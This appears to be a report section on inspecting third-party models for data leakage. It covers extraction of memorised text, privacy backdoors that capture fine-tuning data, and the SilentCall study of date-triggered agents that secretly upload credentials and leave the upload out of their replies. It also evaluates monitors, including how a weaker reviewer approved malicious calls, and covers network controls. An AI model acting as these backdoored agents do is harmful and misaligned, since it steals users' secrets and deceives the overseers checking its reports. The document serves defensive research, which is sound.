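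A failed extraction is weak evidence that the text is absent. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, because the model gave those parts a higher probability than any passage in a book by the same author published after its training. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorised passages had a probability of around 10⁻²¹, far too low to find by repeated sampling.

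The gap matters because an inspector may want to know what the weights contain, while a patient mainly wants to know what a stranger could extract. A stranger can sometimes do better than random attempts. For passages with a probability of about 0.1%, a search that tracks several likely continuations can sometimes find the text on the first try.

### Finding text that nobody suspected

All of these tests require the tester to already have the passage, so a hospital can test for its own notes, but a regulator can't test for records it has never seen. Interpretability would be most valuable if it could reveal those unseen records.

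Extraction studies test whether a passage is stored in a model's weights, but not where. To locate it, an inspector could switch off neurons or attention heads and see which ones lower the passage's probability, much as Lasnier and colleagues did with the heads that carry a language trigger. The inspector would also need to repeat the test on similar text that the model has never seen. If switching off the same neurons or heads made that text harder to predict too, they probably handle general knowledge or grammar rather than one memorised passage. Locating a passage could help an engineer remove it with less damage to the rest of the model. The method would not reveal passages that the inspector doesn't already know, because the inspector needs the text of a passage to measure its probability.

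To find memorised text that they don't already know, an inspector would need an internal sign that memorised passages share and ordinary knowledge lacks. The inspector could then have the model generate text freely and flag anything with that sign. A long run of tokens with very high probabilities is a rough sign of memorisation that doesn't require examining activations, but it would also flag copyright notices and famous speeches. Both methods could also miss an important record, because the model may never generate it.

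Fine-tuned models are easier to search for leaked data because they often reproduce their fine-tuning examples. Microsoft's scanner uses this tendency to find candidate backdoor triggers, and an organisation that receives a fine-tuned model could use the same method to look for someone else's customer data. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't leak text from its much larger pretraining data.

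### Models prepared to capture a customer's data

When an inspector examines a third-party model before purchase, the data the buyer will use to fine-tune it isn't in the weights yet. The inspector has to look for a mechanism that would capture that data later.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built backdoors into pretrained models to capture fine-tuning data. Each backdoor stores a single example in the model's weights during fine-tuning, then shuts off so that later training doesn't overwrite it. Someone who obtains the fine-tuned weights can then recover the example.

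They recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from classifiers built on BERT and on ViT, an image model. In a small image classifier with 64 traps, most of the recovered pictures were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. Some traps failed, either because they stayed open and became unreadable or because they stored a blend of two pictures.

Dozens of examples would be a small share of most companies' data, but a single one could expose a patient or a trade secret. Zhang and colleagues later recovered far more, about three-quarters of the queries in their best practical test. Their attack doesn't require the supplier to have the fine-tuned weights.

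Wen, Marchyok and colleagues had a more limited goal in another 2024 paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors*. They altered language models and image-and-text models so that an outsider could more easily tell whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. This could be harmful even if the outsider never sees the record. For example, if a clinic fine-tunes a model on the records of its HIV patients, learning that someone's record is in the data reveals their diagnosis.

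A supplier may be able to steal a customer's private data without building a distinct trap into the model. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a method called PreCurious, which prepares a model to memorise more of the private data it is later fine-tuned on. Inspectors might find this harder to detect than a trap, because the whole model has become slightly more prone to memorising and no single component is responsible for the leak.

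### Protecting fine-tuning data

The strongest general defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. A number called ε sets the limit. Apart from a small correction, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with ε = 9 it is about 8,100.

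Some developers have used values of ε above 9 because they assumed that real attackers would learn far less than the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr found that an attacker who had tampered with the model before fine-tuning could learn almost as much as the limit permits. The privacy guarantee held, but it is very weak at ε = 9. A company that fine-tunes a model it doesn't trust therefore needs a smaller ε, which means more noise and usually a less accurate model.

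Training an adapter such as LoRA may also help, because a trap that stores data by changing its own weights can't do so if the customer keeps those weights fixed. Feng and Tramèr assumed that the customer updates all of the model's weights, and left LoRA for future work. An attacker might still find a way to capture data in the adapter.

Interpretability has an advantage here that it lacks in searches for backdoors, because the company has the model from before and after fine-tuning and knows exactly which data it used. It could compare the two sets of weights and check whether any part of the change closely resembles a single record. This would suit the traps that Feng and Tramèr built, but probably not an attack like Zhang and colleagues', where the fine-tuned model memorises the data in the ordinary way and the supplier has a special way to extract it.

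Restricting access can be simpler than either kind of inspection. If the company keeps the fine-tuned weights private and lets only its own staff send prompts, the supplier can't use any of these attacks without breaking in or getting help from an insider. If the model runs behind a public chatbot, the supplier can send prompts like anyone else.

### An agent that sends out credentials

An agent can do more direct harm because it can act on private data as well as repeat it. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents for software work that behave normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on, the agents make the tool call needed for the user's request and add another that sends credentials to outside storage.

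The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen models to make six versions. When set to always choose the most likely token, all six sent out the credentials on at least 99.6% of requests with the 2026 date, and no reply mentioned the upload. When the researchers put the same malicious call in a conversation with the original 4- or 8-billion-parameter model, over 90% of the replies mentioned it. The fine-tuned versions left it out because the replies in their training examples described only the legitimate work. Asking such an agent what it has done is therefore not a useful check.

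The researchers tried several ways to detect the backdoor. They trained the clean model in the table the same way as the backdoored one, but without the poisoned examples.

| Check | What the inspector needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small classifier reads every tool call | The agent's tool calls | Caught every malicious call, but flagged 16.35% of harmless ones |
| A language model reviews the calls that the classifier marks as critical | Tool calls and the conversation | Caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of harmless ones |
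| Sampling answers to ordinary prompts at a very high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the malicious call | The call appeared in 2–4% of answers from poisoned models and in none of 12,000 from clean ones |
| Measuring how far the weights moved from the base model | The base model and a clean model | Poisoned weights moved 2.2 times as far as clean ones in the smaller model and 1.5 times in the larger |
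| Measuring how far activations moved on ordinary prompts | The base model and a clean model | 1.04 times as far in the smaller model and 1.2 times in the larger |
| Four safety and truthfulness benchmarks | A clean model | Did not reliably separate poisoned models from clean ones |

The monitor in the first two rows needs no access to the model. It detected 100% of the 3,181 malicious calls in the test, but these were all the same command placed in different conversations. This shows that the monitor reliably recognises that command, but is much weaker evidence of how it would handle a different one. The false-alarm rate of 1.73% is more informative because the harmless calls were varied. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would trigger about 17 false alarms daily.

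Adding a weaker reviewer can also make the monitor worse. When Pallakonda and colleagues used a 0.8-billion-parameter model to review the flagged calls, it approved two malicious ones. In both cases the user had asked about credentials for the same storage service, so the upload looked relevant.

Sampling at high temperature is the most useful of these checks before purchase. Temperature controls how often a model chooses unlikely tokens. At a high enough temperature, the malicious call sometimes appears even without the trigger. If it appears in 2% of answers, an inspector who samples 150 answers has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰).

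An inspector who saw the call might still not recognise it, however. The researchers searched for a string they had planted, whereas an inspector would have to rely on something like the monitor, whose false alarms are nearly as common as a call that appears 2% of the time. Looking for many uploads to the same unfamiliar address might help, since false alarms would involve a wider variety of commands.

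### What the internal checks added

The checks on internals were the weakest of those that showed any effect. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved by comparing the spread of values in each matrix with the base model's. The poisoned models had trained for about twice as many steps as the clean ones, which could explain part of the difference between them. At equal numbers of steps, the ratio for the larger model fell from 1.46 to 1.25, below their suggested threshold of 1.3. They also had only one clean model of each size, so they could not tell how much clean models normally differ.

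A buyer would find this check difficult to use. It requires training a clean model using the supplier's recipe, which the supplier could misreport. A large model repository might be able to afford the training, but most customers could not.

The weak result for activations is compatible with Anthropic's success with probes. Anthropic's probe detected a backdoor when the trigger was present, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues compared activations on prompts dated before the trigger date. A probe might do well on their triggered prompts, but by then the agent is about to make a visible tool call, which a monitor can stop without examining the activations.

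The benchmarks also show why a drop in test scores is an unreliable sign of a backdoor. The larger Qwen model scored 67.0 on TruthfulQA before fine-tuning and 55.6 after the researchers poisoned it. A version fine-tuned without the poison scored 55.3, so ordinary fine-tuning caused the whole drop.

An inspector could find this backdoor most easily by changing the date on the test machine. Because the backdoor succeeds more than 99% of the time, sending a few requests for each year and logging the tool calls would probably expose it. The same approach could cover other triggers that an inspector thinks to test, such as the user's country or account type, but it would miss any that nobody thought to try.

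These experiments show that a supplier could use ordinary methods to build a model that leaks data or steals credentials, but they are not evidence that a released foreign model steals credentials. The agents started as Chinese models, but the researchers added the backdoor themselves, and the original Qwen models never made the malicious call. Zhang and Pei's leaking agents and the models that captured fine-tuning data were also made in the laboratory. A buyer therefore has reason to take precautions without assuming that any particular company has built such a model.

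### Where ordinary controls are enough

An agent can leak a password only if it can read the password and send it somewhere. An organisation that removes either ability doesn't need to inspect the model for this kind of theft. A model that summarises documents, for example, may need no credentials or network access. If an agent has to log in to a service, a separate program can hold the password and log in on the agent's behalf without showing the model the password.

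These controls have to be complete. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) found that a partial network block can still let data out. It also found that allowing only approved destinations, logging, withholding secrets and narrowing the model's tools can stop or expose a leak.

Logs can fail too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) describes a demonstration in which Mitiga Labs published an add-on for agents that looked like a testing tool. Once a developer had installed and activated it, the add-on sent the project's entire code to an outside server and left the audit log empty. The malicious instructions were in the add-on, not the model's weights, but logs could miss a leak caused by either. An organisation should therefore also record traffic at the network, where the agent's own software can't leave it out. It also needs to know roughly what normal traffic looks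 like, because agents ordinarily read files and contact servers.

An agent that needs both private data and outside access is harder to protect. An email assistant has to read and send messages, so blocking either would make it useless. Zhang and Pei's agents pose a similar problem because they disguise stolen information as a search. A list of approved destinations would not stop this if the attacker could read the searches sent to an approved service. Pallakonda and colleagues report that two widely available filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop that attack.

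A probe could be more useful in these cases than it was for SilentCall, because a disguised search looks harmless but the activations might still show that a backdoor has been triggered. Someone would have to test this on agents whose triggers and disguises differ from those used to build the probe. Until then, an organisation can have a person approve anything an agent sends outside the organisation, though people who approve hundreds of harmless messages may stop reading them carefully.

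Tool controls also protect against attackers other than the supplier. If someone hijacks an agent that has no backdoor, using an instruction hidden in an email, inspecting the weights will find nothing wrong, but the agent still can't leak a password it was never given. The same controls do little about memorised training data, because the leak is in the text of the model's answer. To prevent that, an organisation has to limit who can use the model or check its answers against the records it wants to protect.
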